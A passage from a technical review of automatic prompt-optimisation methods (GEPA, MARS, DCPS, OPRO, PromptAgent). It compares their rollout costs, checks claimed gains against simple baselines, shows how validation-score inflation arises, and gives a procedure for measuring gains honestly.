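Agrawal and colleagues compared this rule with two simpler ones on four tasks, using the Qwen3 8B model and leaving the rest of the method unchanged. The average score was 48.8 without refinement, 54.9 with a greedy rule that always developed the best candidate, 54.0 with a beam of four, and 61.3 with the Pareto rule. The greedy rule tended to find one improvement early and then use the rest of its budget on failed attempts to improve on it.

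GEPA also instructs the rewriting model to include all "niche and domain specific" facts found in the traces, so its prompts tend to be long and detailed. In a system that answers questions from Wikipedia, the seed prompt for the second search contained only an instruction to produce a query. The refined prompt added that the second search should look for whatever the first one had missed. For example, if the first document gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the query should name the region.

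An optional addition called Merge combines two candidates that have improved different prompts of the same system. It raised the average over six tasks from 65.2 to 66.4 on GPT-4.1 Mini, but lowered it from 54.9 to 52.4 on Qwen3 8B. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the difference to using the same settings for both models. This suggests that such additions need tuning for each model, and the rollout count does not include that work.

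### Separate agents for the rewriting

*MARS* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits the rewriter's job between four agents, which are separate calls to a language model with different instructions. A fifth agent, the target, is the generator. The agent it calls the critic judges another agent's questions and never sees the generator's output.

1. The planner reads the goal of the task, an example input and the seed prompt, and writes a list of sub-goals for improving the prompt.
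2. For the first sub-goal, the teacher asks a question about the prompt in the style of a Socratic dialogue.
3. The critic checks whether the question is clear and relevant. If it isn't, the teacher revises it, at most once.
4. The student answers by rewriting the prompt.
5. The agents repeat steps 2 to 4 for each remaining sub-goal.
6. The target runs the finished prompt, and a program measures its accuracy.
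7. The agents go through the sub-goals again, up to ten times in all, and stop when accuracy rises by less than one percentage point.

With DeepSeek-V2.5 as the model, MARS averaged 85.1% on 12 general tasks, compared with 79.1% for OPRO, 76.3% for ProTeGi, 74.1% for APE and 65.0% for the original prompts. These margins probably overstate MARS's advantage, because the published algorithm computes the accuracy in step 6 on the test set, so the stopping rule uses the same examples as the final evaluation.

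Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the system and measured average accuracy on six of the tasks. It was 79.6% for the full system, 76.0% without the critic, 72.8% without the planner, and 68.3% without the whole dialogue between teacher, critic and student. The last figure is weak support for the dialogue, because without it nothing rewrites the prompt and the planner's sub-goals go straight to the generator. A fairer test would replace the three agents with a single call that asks for a better prompt.

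MARS uses little feedback from the generator. In the published algorithm, the teacher and student never receive the generator's errors, and the score is used only to decide when to stop. If the gains are real, they must come mostly from the model's existing knowledge of how to write prompts. This fits Melcer and colleagues' finding that a model can often improve a prompt without seeing any examples.

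### What each method pays for

The table gives the size of a full search with the published settings. Some figures are calculated from those settings, and the methods ran on different tasks, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Method | Prompts tested | Examples per prompt | Generator runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| APE | about 50 | a small sample, then more for the survivors | depends on the sample |
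| ProTeGi | up to about 170 | 12 to 50 | roughly 3,400 to 9,700 |
| OPRO | up to 1,600 | about 260 | up to about 416,000 |
| GEPA (HotpotQA, Qwen3 8B) | 64, of which about 20 reach validation | 3, then 300 | 6,871 |
| MARS | up to 10 | the whole test set | up to 10 passes through the test set |

APE and OPRO use their budgets to try many candidates. ProTeGi uses part of its budget to find errors, and tests each candidate only briefly. GEPA tests few candidates, but tests the promising ones thoroughly. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several Wikipedia documents, the comparison on three training examples takes six rollouts per rewrite, so 64 rewrites take 384. A full validation takes 300, and the budget has room for about 20, so validation uses more than nine-tenths of the budget. Agrawal and colleagues suggest saving rollouts with smaller or changing validation sets, but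 leave this to future work.

The rewriting calls cost little by comparison. GEPA made between 17 and 92 of them per run, so a team can afford a stronger, more expensive model as the rewriter even if the generator has to be cheap.

A larger set of scoring examples does not always make it easier to choose between prompts. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, studied a search in which each of N prompts answers K questions M times. They split the expected spread V of the measured scores into two parts:

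V = V(chance) + (1/N) × [ (p₁ − p̄)² + … + (p_N − p̄)² ]

Here p₁ to p_N are the prompts' true accuracies on the K questions, and p̄ is their average. The first part comes from randomness in the generator's answers and is inversely proportional to K × M. The second part is the real difference between the prompts and is the only part a search can use. If different prompts do better on different questions, these differences cancel out as K grows, and the second part shrinks too.

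This happened on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, where adding questions made the real differences between 16 prompts smaller relative to the random variation. On IFBench, which tests whether a model obeys precise instructions about its output, that ratio stayed the same because a prompt that helped with one question usually helped with others. So the small model Qwen3-4B gained from GEPA on IFBench but not on AIME.

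Gao and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a rewriter on just the two AIME problems on which the prompts differed most. The resulting prompt improved results on other reasoning tests, whereas training on all 30 problems had achieved nothing. For some tasks, then, a few revealing examples may guide the search better than many ordinary ones, but this doesn't justify using a smaller test set for the final measurement.

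### An audit against plain generate-and-select

All of the elaborate methods generate prompts, score them and keep the best, as the simple method does, but they also add criticism, histories, traces or planning. A gain over the seed prompt therefore doesn't show that the additions helped. Testing that requires running the simple method on the same tasks.

In *Simplicity Goes Far*, Chen (2026) used a simplified relative of APE called Demonstration-Conditioned Prompt Search (DCPS). It shows the rewriter a few random training examples, asks for a prompt, scores that prompt on a fixed set of 15 to 50 validation examples, and keeps it if it scores higher than the best so far. Each new request uses different examples but includes no feedback about earlier prompts. Chen ran DCPS on the six tasks from the GEPA experiments and reran GEPA for comparison. GPT-4.1-mini was both the generator and the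 rewriter.

| Task | DCPS score | GEPA score | DCPS rollouts | GEPA rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions across several documents) | 59.0 | 65.0 | 1,020 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (finding the documents to check a claim) | 54.7 | 49.7 | 7,068 | 7,051 |
| IFBench (precise output instructions) | 51.5 | 49.8 | 620 | 3,593 |
| PUPA (hiding private details from an outside model) | 94.1 | 90.1 | 920 | 2,426 |
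| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 48.0 | 48.0 | 320 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math (mathematics) | 59.5 | 64.2 | 620 | 1,839 |
| Average | 61.1 | 61.1 | 1,761 | 3,936 |

DCPS and GEPA have the same average score to two decimal places, while the unrefined prompts averaged 50.2. DCPS used 55% fewer rollouts than GEPA and cost an average of $7.70 per task, compared with $11.34. MIPROv2, an optimiser that uses a statistical model to search for good combinations of instructions and worked examples, reached only 56.9 with GEPA's full budget.

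Although the averages were tied, each method did better on different tasks. GEPA led by 6.0 points on HotpotQA and 4.7 on LiveBench-Math, which both involve a good deal of reasoning. DCPS led on IFBench and PUPA, where a short, clear statement of the rules helps a lot. On Qwen3-8B the averages were again close, at 62.1 for DCPS and 62.5 for GEPA. GEPA led there on HotpotQA and both mathematics tests.

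The tie also depends on which HoVer run is counted. Chen first gave DCPS 620 rollouts on this task, as on several others, and it scored only 45.7. The table shows a second run with as many rollouts as GEPA had. If the table used the first run, DCPS would average 59.6, 1.5 points less than GEPA, with about 690 rollouts per task. That is arguably an even better result for the number of rollouts used.

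Much of the saving in rollouts on HotpotQA comes from the smaller validation set rather than the simpler method. DCPS tested 20 prompts on 50 validation questions each. GEPA's budget also covers about 20 full validations, but with 300 questions each. If GEPA had used 50 questions, the same number of rewrites and validations would have taken roughly 1,400 rollouts. GEPA could use a smaller validation set without giving up reflection, but Chen did not test it with a budget reduced to match that of DCPS, so it is unknown whether it would still have found equally good prompts.

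Chen did test the opposite change by giving DCPS more rollouts on HotpotQA. With 6,120 rollouts, its score on GPT-4.1-mini rose from 59.0 to 63.7, which removed most of GEPA's six-point lead. On Qwen3-8B, its score fell from 61.3 to 60.3, compared with GEPA's 63.3. On LiveBench-Math, tripling the rollouts raised the validation scores but lowered the test scores. GEPA's advantage on these tasks may come from traces that show which step of a long process failed, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the traces from the effects of the Pareto rule and the other parts of GEPA.

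These are also single runs, which is the audit's greatest weakness. Chen describes them as points on a graph of cost and performance, not as a reliable ranking. Comparing them with the original GEPA experiments gives some idea of how much results can vary. Agrawal and colleagues reported an average of 65.2 for GEPA on the same six tasks with GPT-4.1 Mini, 4.1 points higher than in Chen's rerun. The score before refinement was also 2.8 points higher, so part of the gap comes from the set-up and not from the search. Even so, differences of one or two points between methods are too small to rely on. The audit also leaves out code generation, summarisation and tool use, where detailed feedback might matter more.

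The audit also includes a better-controlled experiment on StablePrompt, an optimiser that trains its rewriter by reinforcement learning during the search. Chen froze the rewriter and left almost everything else unchanged, using three random seeds and the small model Gemma 1.1 7B. On standard classification tasks, the frozen version scored about the same as the trained one (77.1 against 76.7). Training helped by 2.3 points on tasks with free-text answers and by 1.8 points on the MMLU exam. It also helped by 4.4 points on tasks that involve inferring an instruction from examples, but the frozen version closed that gap when it ran for 100 passes through the data instead of 30.

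On the classification tasks, the frozen version cost about a third as much because it used a cheaper graphics processor, even though its runs were slightly longer.

Older experiments are less favourable to the simple method. When Yang and colleagues had a model write 50 prompts for GSM8K in a single step, none beat the starting prompt, which scored 60.8% on the test set. OPRO found a prompt that scored 76.3% within five steps of eight prompts each. But the model wrote all 50 prompts in response to essentially the same request, whereas DCPS changes the examples every time, which probably makes its candidates more varied. The rewriter was also a 2023 model. Chen suggests that today's models have already learned enough about writing prompts that a few examples are sufficient, though the audit didn't test this directly.

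The price of the search may matter less than the length of the prompt it produces, because the user pays for the whole prompt on every input. In Chen's experiments, DCPS produced the shortest prompts on all six tasks. On HotpotQA its prompts came to 591 tokens (a token is a short word or part of a word), compared with 2,105 for GEPA. At $0.40 per million input tokens, the price Chen's figures imply, the difference comes to about $600 over a million questions, while the two searches differ in price by only a few dollars. The extra $600 could still be worth paying if the model really answers 6% more of the questions correctly with the longer prompt.

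For most tasks it makes sense to try generate-and-select first. The company with the support tickets could ask for 20 prompts, show the rewriter different tickets each time, and test each prompt on the 40 validation tickets. This would take 820 calls, fewer than ten rounds of the loop with a critic would take. If the best prompt is not good enough, and particularly if the task has several steps that depend on each other, the company can try a reflective search starting from that prompt.

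## Checking that the gain is real

A refinement loop keeps the highest-scoring candidate, so it nearly always ends with a prompt that beat the seed prompt on the validation set. Some of that lead, and sometimes all of it, is luck. A team can save money by checking before the search whether the task leaves any room for improvement, but it needs a separate check afterwards to measure how much better the new prompt is.

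### Testing for room to improve

In *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026; not the team behind MARS) tested six refinement methods on four tasks, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the generator. The methods included APE, OPRO and a version of DSPy's method. Each run tried about 100 candidate prompts on 20 training questions, then scored the best one on 100 test questions. They ran every combination of method and task three times, and 49% of the 72 runs ended with a prompt that scored below the unrefined one.

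| Task | Unrefined prompt | Average of the six methods | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 68.0 | 72.8 | 74.8 |
| Feedback-Bench | 82.4 | 82.2 | 83.5 |
| WildBench | 68.9 | 68.1 | 69.6 |
| XSum | 76.0 | 75.8 | 76.6 |

The 49% covers all four tasks, but results differed sharply between them. All six methods improved the average score on HelpSteer2, so most of the failures must come from the other three tasks, where up to 35 of the 54 runs scored below the original prompt. The losses there were mostly small, averaging less than one point. If refinement had no effect, about half of the refined prompts would still score below the original by chance, so these results suggest little effect rather than serious damage.

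HelpSteer2 requires rubric ratings in JSON, while the other tasks accept free text, which Haiku already writes well. Haiku can produce the JSON ratings but writes ordinary prose unless the prompt tells it otherwise. The three methods that scored above 74 all found the format independently. This agrees with Melcer and colleagues' finding that loops mostly find the task's format and general instructions.

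Zhang and colleagues turned this into a test that they estimate takes ten minutes and costs $5. A team generates 10 to 20 candidate prompts and runs them on 20 questions. If the best candidate beats the unrefined prompt by more than 2 points, a full search is worthwhile. If not, the team should keep the unrefined prompt.

The threshold comes from the same four tasks it is supposed to sort. The best method gained 6.8 points on HelpSteer2 and at most 1.1 on the others, so any threshold between those figures would have separated HelpSteer2 from the rest. The gains also come from full searches and were measured on 100 questions, so they are poor evidence for a test with 20 questions.

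The study's other generator, Amazon Nova Lite, is a counterexample. Under the same threshold, its full searches pass on HelpSteer2 because the best method gained 2.1 points, even though the other five methods lost points. They fail on Feedback-Bench, where four of the six methods improved but the best gain was 1.5 points.

Zhang and colleagues also studied pipelines in which one model call prepares material for another. They tried all 100 combinations of ten prompts for each step, on three tasks and both models. They found no significant evidence that the best prompt for one step depended on the prompt for the other, so a team can probably refine each prompt in a simple pipeline separately. This may not hold for steps that share a memory or feed back into each other.

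### How large a gain luck can produce

A score on n questions has a standard error, which is roughly how far it typically lies from the score the prompt would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. If each answer is either right or wrong and the prompt's true accuracy is p, then

standard error = √( p × (1 − p) / n )

At 70% accuracy, this is 10.2 percentage points on 20 questions, 4.6 on 100 and 2.0 on 500.

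Choosing the best of many candidates makes the problem worse. Suppose 20 candidates all have a true accuracy of 70%, and each answers a different set of 20 questions. The best will score about 88% on average. If they all answer the same questions, some of the luck cancels out, since an easy batch helps every candidate. This mattered in the pipeline experiment, where question difficulty explained 19% to 91% of the variation in scores and the prompt for either step explained less than 1%.

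The luck that remains comes from questions on which the prompts get different results. Let q be the share of questions on which two equally good prompts differ. The best of K such candidates will then beat an equally good seed prompt by an average of roughly

lead from luck = c(K) × √( q / (2n) )

where c(K) is the expected value of the largest of K random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.03 for 4 candidates and 1.87 for 20. If q is 20%, the best of 20 candidates leads by about 13 points on 20 questions, and still by 2.6 on 500, without being any better than the seed.

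This is a special case of a formula from Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. When the candidates do differ in quality, part of the winner's lead over the average candidate is real, and that part is on average

s² / (s² + e²)

where s is the spread of the candidates' true accuracies and e is the spread of the errors in measuring them. In Hu and Tang's experiments with small Qwen models, the real part was between 1% and 51% of the measured lead with 16 questions.

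The test for room to improve is therefore much too easy to pass. With right-or-wrong scoring on 20 questions, each question is worth 5 points, so the best of 20 candidates can pass by getting only one more answer right than the seed prompt. Graded scores vary less, but if equally good prompts typically differ by 10 points out of 100 on any one question, the best of 20 would still lead by about 3 points by luck alone. A sounder test would compare the best candidate with the seed prompt again on a few hundred new questions.

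A failed test is more informative than a pass, because luck tends to inflate the best candidate's score and the candidate still didn't beat the baseline. But a failure doesn't prove that no better prompt exists. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) points out that nobody can observe the best possible score directly, and that finding a better prompt only sets a lower limit on the room for improvement.

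The result can also depend on the search method. In *Compile as Hypothesis*, Yang and Li (2026) used GPT-6 on a financial-analysis task where an optimiser called ESPO accepted no new prompts. Another optimiser, GEPA, raised the score from 70.4 to 84.4 (the paper also gives a figure of 89.1). About 3.5 points of the gain came from a section that copied the critic's scoring rules into the prompt. With only 20 test examples, the size of the gain is very uncertain, but one method's failure is weak evidence that another would fail.

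### What happens to the winner on new examples

Hu and Tang measured the inflation directly by scoring prompts on 600 examples that the search never used. In their own loops, the final validation score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 validation examples and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. They then tested GEPA, with Qwen3.5-4B as the generator and 16 validation examples. The averages over five runs were:

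| Task | Gain on the 16 validation examples | Gain on the 600 new examples |
|---|---|---|
| TREC (sorting questions by type) | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Banking77 (sorting messages from bank customers) | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 6.2 | −0.9 |

With 256 validation examples, the two measurements differed by at most 3 points. GEPA's real gains were about the same with the smaller set, probably because it left more of the budget for rewriting. MIPROv2 found better prompts with the larger set, gaining 11.4 points on TREC instead of 5.8. So a small validation set can be enough to guide a search, depending on the method, but not to measure the result.

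Inflated validation scores matter most when the seed prompt is already good, because there is little real improvement to find. Hu and Tang restarted GEPA from its own best prompt, again with 16 validation examples. Judged by validation score, the gains were 25.0 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

Other studies found gaps of varying size. In *SPLICE* (2026), a search on a sentiment-classification task gained 5.9 points on the validation set but only 0.1 on the test set. The gap was smaller in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), where 17 refined prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on validation and 5.2 on test. The worst result is in *MAGE* (2026), where GEPA's prompts scored 34.0% on the test set, compared with 62.4% for the seed prompt. That experiment had only 30 training and 50 test examples, but it repeated the search five times, so one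 unlucky run can't explain the result.

*PACE* (2026) likens the usual rule of keeping any prompt that scores higher to running a long series of significance tests on the same data without correcting for their number. Hu and Tang tried several stricter rules, but none reliably improved the final prompts. With 16 validation examples on TREC, requiring a statistically significant improvement reduced the real gain by 7.4 points on one model and 12.3 on another, because the loop rejected good prompts along with bad ones. These results favour letting the loop accept prompts freely and checking the result at the end.

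### A procedure for the final check

The following steps protect against most of these errors.

1. Before the search, set aside a test set of a few hundred examples. Put all the examples about one topic, document or customer in the same set, so that the test covers topics the search never used.
2. Run the whole search at least three times, and report every result instead of the best one.
3. Run the seed prompt and the refined prompts on the same test examples on the same day, with the settings that the finished system will use.
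4. Report the average difference between the prompts with a 95% confidence interval.
5. If anyone uses the test results to choose between prompts, collect new examples for the final measurement.
6. Read the winning prompt, and check any requirements that the score leaves out.

*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* used three searches per condition. Three searches are enough to expose an obvious fluke but too few to estimate how much the results vary, just as five runs were too few to settle some of the wrong-answer experiments.

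The seed prompt needs a fresh run because online models can change without notice. Yang and Li ran the same prompt on the same science questions twice within 48 hours, and accuracy fell from about 87% to 65%, apparently because the provider had changed its service. They also found an intermediary company sending requests to a different model during outages. Even without such changes, the same request can produce different answers. *SPEAR* (2026) found this with GPT-4o on borderline cases at temperature 0, a setting that should remove randomness.

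For the confidence interval, take each example's score with the new prompt minus its score with the old one. If d is the average of these differences and v is their standard deviation, the interval is approximately

d ± 1.96 × v / √n

The support-ticket company's new prompt got 31 of 40 validation tickets right, compared with 28 for the seed prompt. If it fixed five errors and introduced two, the gain is 7.5 points with an interval from about −5 to 20, so the new prompt could easily be worse. On 300 test tickets, a prompt that fixed 40 errors and introduced 22 would have a smaller gain of 6.0 points, but its interval would run from about 1 to 11, which is fairly good evidence of an improvement.

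The formula assumes that examples are independent. Answers to questions about the same document tend to be right or wrong together, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that accounting for this can more than triple the standard error. For a single accuracy score measured on fewer than a few hundred examples, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends other methods, such as the Wilson score interval, because the usual formula gives intervals that are too narrow. *evalci* (2026) presents a free software library that calculates intervals and significance tests from a table of scores.

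The fifth step matters even when the alternative prompts come from a finished search. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) compared the prompts an optimiser returned with those it discarded. Picking the best discarded prompt by its test score suggested that the optimiser had missed a gain of 2.1 points, but the gain disappeared when the prompt was picked on one half of the test set and measured on the other.

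A team with few labelled examples can still correct most of the inflation in its reported gain. Hu and Tang scored the seed prompt and the current prompt on 64 unused examples, which took 128 model calls. This removed the average bias and reduced the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. Measuring a gain of a few points would still take a few hundred examples.

### Overfitting in a research agent

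Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, followed most of this procedure with a system that searches a fixed collection of news articles and writes reports with citations. They used GEPA to refine two prompts, one for planning and writing the report and one for searching. GPT-5.4 was the generator and GPT-5.5 the rewriter. Each report received the score

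score = answer × ( 0.25 × links + 0.30 × relevance + 0.30 × support + 0.15 × numbering )

where "answer" is 1 if the report contains the correct answer and 0 if it doesn't. The other terms range from 0 to 1 and measure whether the links work, whether the cited pages are relevant, whether they support the claims, and whether the citations have the right numbers.

Lumer and colleagues used 24 training tasks, 24 validation tasks and 500 test tasks, with no topic in more than one set. They ran the search three times.

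| Search | Gain on validation | Gain on test | 95% interval for the test gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.079 | 0.051 to 0.107 |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.130 | 0.104 to 0.156 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.112 | 0.086 to 0.140 |

All three test gains are clearly above zero, so refinement worked. But the validation gain was about 2.6 times the test gain in the first search and 1.3 times in the third.

Nearly half the text of the winning prompts from the first search was a list of training questions with their answers and sources, under headings such as "Known Benchmark Facts". These memorised answers could hardly have caused the inflated score, because the validation tasks covered other topics.

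Lumer and colleagues also tested the idea directly by running the refined prompts on the 24 training questions. The gain was only 0.090, about the same as on the test set, and the share of reports with the correct answer did not rise. On new questions about the training topics, the refined prompts helped less where the list contained an answer (0.071) than where it didn't (0.154).

The gap more likely comes from luck in choosing between seven candidates on 24 tasks. The published figures imply that the change in score varied from task to task with a standard deviation of about 0.32, which gives a standard error of 0.065 for a comparison on 24 tasks and 0.014 on 500. Noise of that size could account for most of the gap, but this explanation remains an inference because Lumer and colleagues did not repeat the search with a larger validation set.

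A version without the list of memorised answers scored 0.036 lower on 100 test tasks, but the interval for the difference included zero. The list was probably useless, though 100 tasks are too few to be sure. It also made the prompts longer and harder to check, and answers that were correct during the search could later go out of date.

In a further experiment, the rewriter received a single overall score instead of part-by-part comments. Validation scores rose by 0.040 on average, but scores on new topics fell by 0.021. Only two searches used this setup, so the size of the loss is uncertain, but a team that looked only at validation scores would have adopted a worse prompt.

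Language models judged the citations throughout, and a refined prompt might raise the scores from one judge without improving the reports. To check this, Lumer and colleagues rescored 12 tasks with a model from another company, Claude Opus 4.8. The gain was larger with this judge, at 0.129 compared with 0.069. Twelve tasks are very few, but they showed no sign that the original judges had produced the gain.

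### Requirements that the score leaves out

Most prompts also contain requirements that the critic doesn't score, and the rewriter can drop these without lowering the score. Han and Kim (2026) studied how often this happens in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, with hypotheses, measurements and tests fixed in advance. They ran GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad three times each on three tasks, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the generator.

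Their seed prompt for question answering required only a single JSON object, with citations to the supplied paragraphs and an answer of at most 20 words. It also told the model to answer "UNANSWERABLE" if the text was insufficient. The optimisers received only the accuracy of the answers. Afterwards, a program checked each requirement on every test example and subtracted the number of faults that refinement had fixed from the number it had introduced.

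On HotpotQA, accuracy rose by 21 to 34 points, but citation faults also rose by 10.7 to 41.6 points because Han and Kim had limited replies to 200 tokens. The rise in faults had seemed to confirm the worry. They ran the same prompts again with a limit of 1,024 tokens.

| HotpotQA results | Seed prompt | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, 200 tokens | 19.3% | 53.6% | 40.6% | 51.7% |
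| Correct answers, 1,024 tokens | 19.3% | 62.2% | 63.9% | 54.9% |
| No readable JSON object, 200 tokens | 0.7% | 27.5% | 47.0% | 13.9% |
| No readable JSON object, 1,024 tokens | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Net change in citation faults, 200 tokens | – | +22.3 | +41.6 | +10.7 |
| Net change in citation faults, 1,024 tokens | – | −3.6 | −3.3 | −2.2 |

The refined prompts led the model to write its reasoning before the JSON object, and under the 200-token limit many replies ended before the object appeared. Han and Kim had decided in advance to count these replies as breaking every content requirement. This rule accounts for 1,092 of the 1,110 new citation faults. With the longer limit, the faults disappeared, accuracy rose further, and MIPROv2 went from the worst of the three optimisers to the best.

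At both token limits, some replies to the refined prompts broke the requirement to write only JSON. With 1,024 tokens, between 26% and 62% of replies began with reasoning, although the prompt usually still contained that instruction. A program that searches for the JSON object can handle this, but one that expects only JSON will fail. Replies to the seed prompt also broke the strict format rule 90% of the time, mostly by putting formatting marks around the object.

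Han and Kim found the role of the length limit only after seeing the results, so they had not preregistered this part of the study. The serious effects also appeared with only one task and one generator. Still, their explanation is convincing because the rerun changed only the limit.

Two simple safeguards worked badly. A filter that rejected any prompt with a net increase in faults threw out all 21 refined candidates on HotpotQA, so the whole gain in accuracy was lost. Giving a score of zero to any reply that broke a requirement improved the format but lowered accuracy by 6 points for GEPA and 14 for TextGrad, and MIPROv2 returned the seed prompt. It is probably better to use the real length limit and parsing software from the start, and to count cut-off and unreadable replies separately from wrong answers. If the length limit is too low for the task, better wording won't help. When Yang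 and Li set it at 150 tokens, all the methods they tried scored close to the minimum.

### Which changes help and which harm

A refined prompt usually contains many changes, some of which may be harmful, but a test score measures only their combined effect. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (Gong and Wen, 2026) examines 2,095 pairs of consecutive prompts from DSPy searches, covering five models and 11 datasets. For each kind of edit, it compares the change in accuracy between pairs with and without that edit, weighting the pairs to account for differences between the earlier prompts. Four of the 75 comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

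| Edit | Type of task | Difference in accuracy (points) | Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| More redundant or irrelevant text | Joining the last letters of words | −6.0 | 1 |
| More encouragement to monitor its own reasoning | Joining the last letters of words | +6.2 | 1 |
| Reminders such as "make sure to" or "do not" | Arithmetic | −10.3 | 2 |
| Requests to be brief or simple | Logic | −8.3 | 2 |

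The arithmetic result comes mostly from one dataset, MultiArith, where the unweighted difference was −27.7 points. On GSM8K it was −1.9, from only 14 edits. The models also started with an average accuracy of 97% on these tasks, so accuracy could fall much further than it could rise.

The effect of asking for brevity is more consistent, with scores falling 9.9 points on one logic dataset and 7.1 on the other. This fits Han and Kim's experiment, in which the higher-scoring prompts made the model reason at length before answering. A request for brevity may remove reasoning the model needs.

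None of this proves that the edits caused the differences. Optimisers often change several things at once, and they may add reminders mainly when a prompt is already doing badly, so Gong and Wen describe their results as associations. The table is most useful as a list of sentences to suspect. A team can delete such a sentence from its refined prompt and compare the two versions on validation examples, as Melcer and colleagues did section by section, then measure the final version on the test set.

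## Comparing an optimised prompt with an expert's

A refined prompt can clearly beat its seed prompt on a large test set and still be worse than what a competent person could write in an afternoon. Many papers therefore also compare the refined prompt with a "human" prompt. But a "human" prompt can be anything from one careless line to a prompt written by a panel of specialists, and the size of the gain depends heavily on which of these is used for comparison.

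### Four kinds of human baseline

| Baseline | Where it comes from | What a win over it shows |
|---|---|---|
| One-line seed | Anyone, in a minute | The search does something useful |
| Prompt shipped with a benchmark | The people who built the dataset, often for an older model or for human readers | The search beats a default |
| Expert's prompt | Someone who knows the task or knows prompting, after a stated amount of work | The search could replace that work |
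| Expert's prompt as the seed | The same person, with the search starting from the finished prompt | The search adds something to that work |

Ordinary manual work can produce a good part of the gain reported for an optimised prompt. *Large Language Model Automated Extraction of Clinical Signs and Symptoms* tested a model on extracting symptoms from 236 Dutch emergency department reports. The model found 81.0% of the symptoms with a minimal prompt and 85.9% with a prompt that researchers had improved, for instance by explaining symptoms and medical abbreviations. Each figure has a margin of error of nearly six points. If an optimised prompt also reached 85.9%, it could be reported as a gain of almost five points over the minimal prompt, even though it was no better than the researchers' version.

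The optimisation software can also affect the comparison. *Is It Time To Treat Prompts As Code?* (2025) compared a carefully written manual prompt with a simple prompt in DSPy, before and after DSPy had optimised its examples. Even the unoptimised DSPy version beat the manual prompt. Comparing only the manual and optimised prompts would have overstated the benefit of the search, because part of the gain came from the way DSPy structures a request.

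### Early claims of human-level prompts

Zhou and colleagues called APE "human-level" in 2022 because its instructions matched or beat the human-written ones that came with the benchmark. Most of the tasks were simple, such as giving a word's antonym, so an expert would have had little to add.

A year later, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) claimed that their method, *PromptAgent*, produces prompts as good as experts'. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique for planning several moves ahead. The seed prompt is the root of the tree, and each branch is a revision made in response to a group of errors.

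1. Start at the seed prompt and follow the most promising branch at each level. The rule for choosing it has the same form as ProTeGi's UCB rule, so branches with few visits get a bonus.
2. At the end of the branch, run the generator on batches of training examples. Ask a stronger model to explain the errors and write several new prompts.
3. Score the new prompts on held-out examples, continue from the best one, and repeat until the branch reaches its maximum depth.
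4. Use these scores to update the estimated value of every revision along the branch.
5. Go back to step 1. After 12 rounds, return the best prompt on the best branch.

The search can return to an earlier prompt when a series of revisions performs badly. On five tasks it averaged 75.4, compared with 69.8 for a greedy search and 69.7 for a beam search that explored the same number of prompts.

The main experiments covered 12 tasks, with GPT-3.5 as the generator and GPT-4 as the critic and rewriter. PromptAgent's prompts averaged 78 out of 100. The next table uses the published scores to show how their lead depends on which human prompt they are compared with.

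| Human prompt | Average score | PromptAgent's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Short instruction, usually from the original dataset | 55 | 23 |
| Worked examples with step-by-step reasoning | 66 | 12 |
| The best of four kinds of hand-made prompt on each task | 70 | 8 |

The last row slightly overstates how well the human prompts do, because it uses whichever prompt had the best test score. But a team choosing between a search and a few standard manual techniques would see a difference closer to the 8 than to the 23. On an object-counting task, the worked examples scored 96.0 and PromptAgent scored 86.0.

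No specialist worked at length on any of these human prompts, and Wang and colleagues describe the short instructions as a generic level of prompt engineering. The "expert-level" claim is mostly about what the refined prompts contain. For finding disease names in medical text, the human prompt was a single sentence and scored 52.1, while PromptAgent's prompt scored 64.5. PromptAgent's prompt included instructions to leave out genes, proteins and inheritance patterns, and an explanation that "locus" means a place in the genome. A biomedical specialist might write such guidance, but none was asked to write a prompt for comparison.

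### Twenty hours by hand

*The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, includes one of the few direct comparisons between an optimiser and an experienced prompt engineer. The task was to recognise "entrapment" in posts from an online support forum for people with suicidal thoughts. Entrapment means a desperate wish to escape an unbearable situation and a feeling that there is no way out. Two trained coders had labelled 221 posts. The engineer, who was also the survey's lead author, received 121 of them for development and a short briefing on the concept. The other 100 were the test set.

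The work took 47 steps and about 20 hours. At first the F1 score was zero because the model didn't return answers in a usable form, and it often gave mental health advice instead of a label. Changing to another version of GPT-4 stopped the advice. The first working prompt scored 0.40, and adding ten labelled posts raised this to 0.45. The best prompt scored 0.53. It included ten posts with explanations of their labels that the model had written.

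The engineer had also accidentally pasted a professor's email about the project's goals into the best prompt twice. Removing the duplicate lowered F1 to 0.45, and so did replacing the names in the email with random ones. Simply repeating a run could change the score by up to 0.04. The best prompt's score of 0.53 was probably partly luck, since it was the highest of dozens of scores on the same 121 posts.

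DSPy then ran for 16 iterations, choosing examples and model-written demonstrations that raised F1 on the development posts. Its best prompt scored 0.548 on the test set, much better than any of the engineer's prompts there. The engineer's 0.53 is a development score, so comparing it with 0.548 understates the gap. The published precision and recall imply that 21 of the 100 test posts showed entrapment. DSPy's prompt found 20 of them and raised 32 false alarms.

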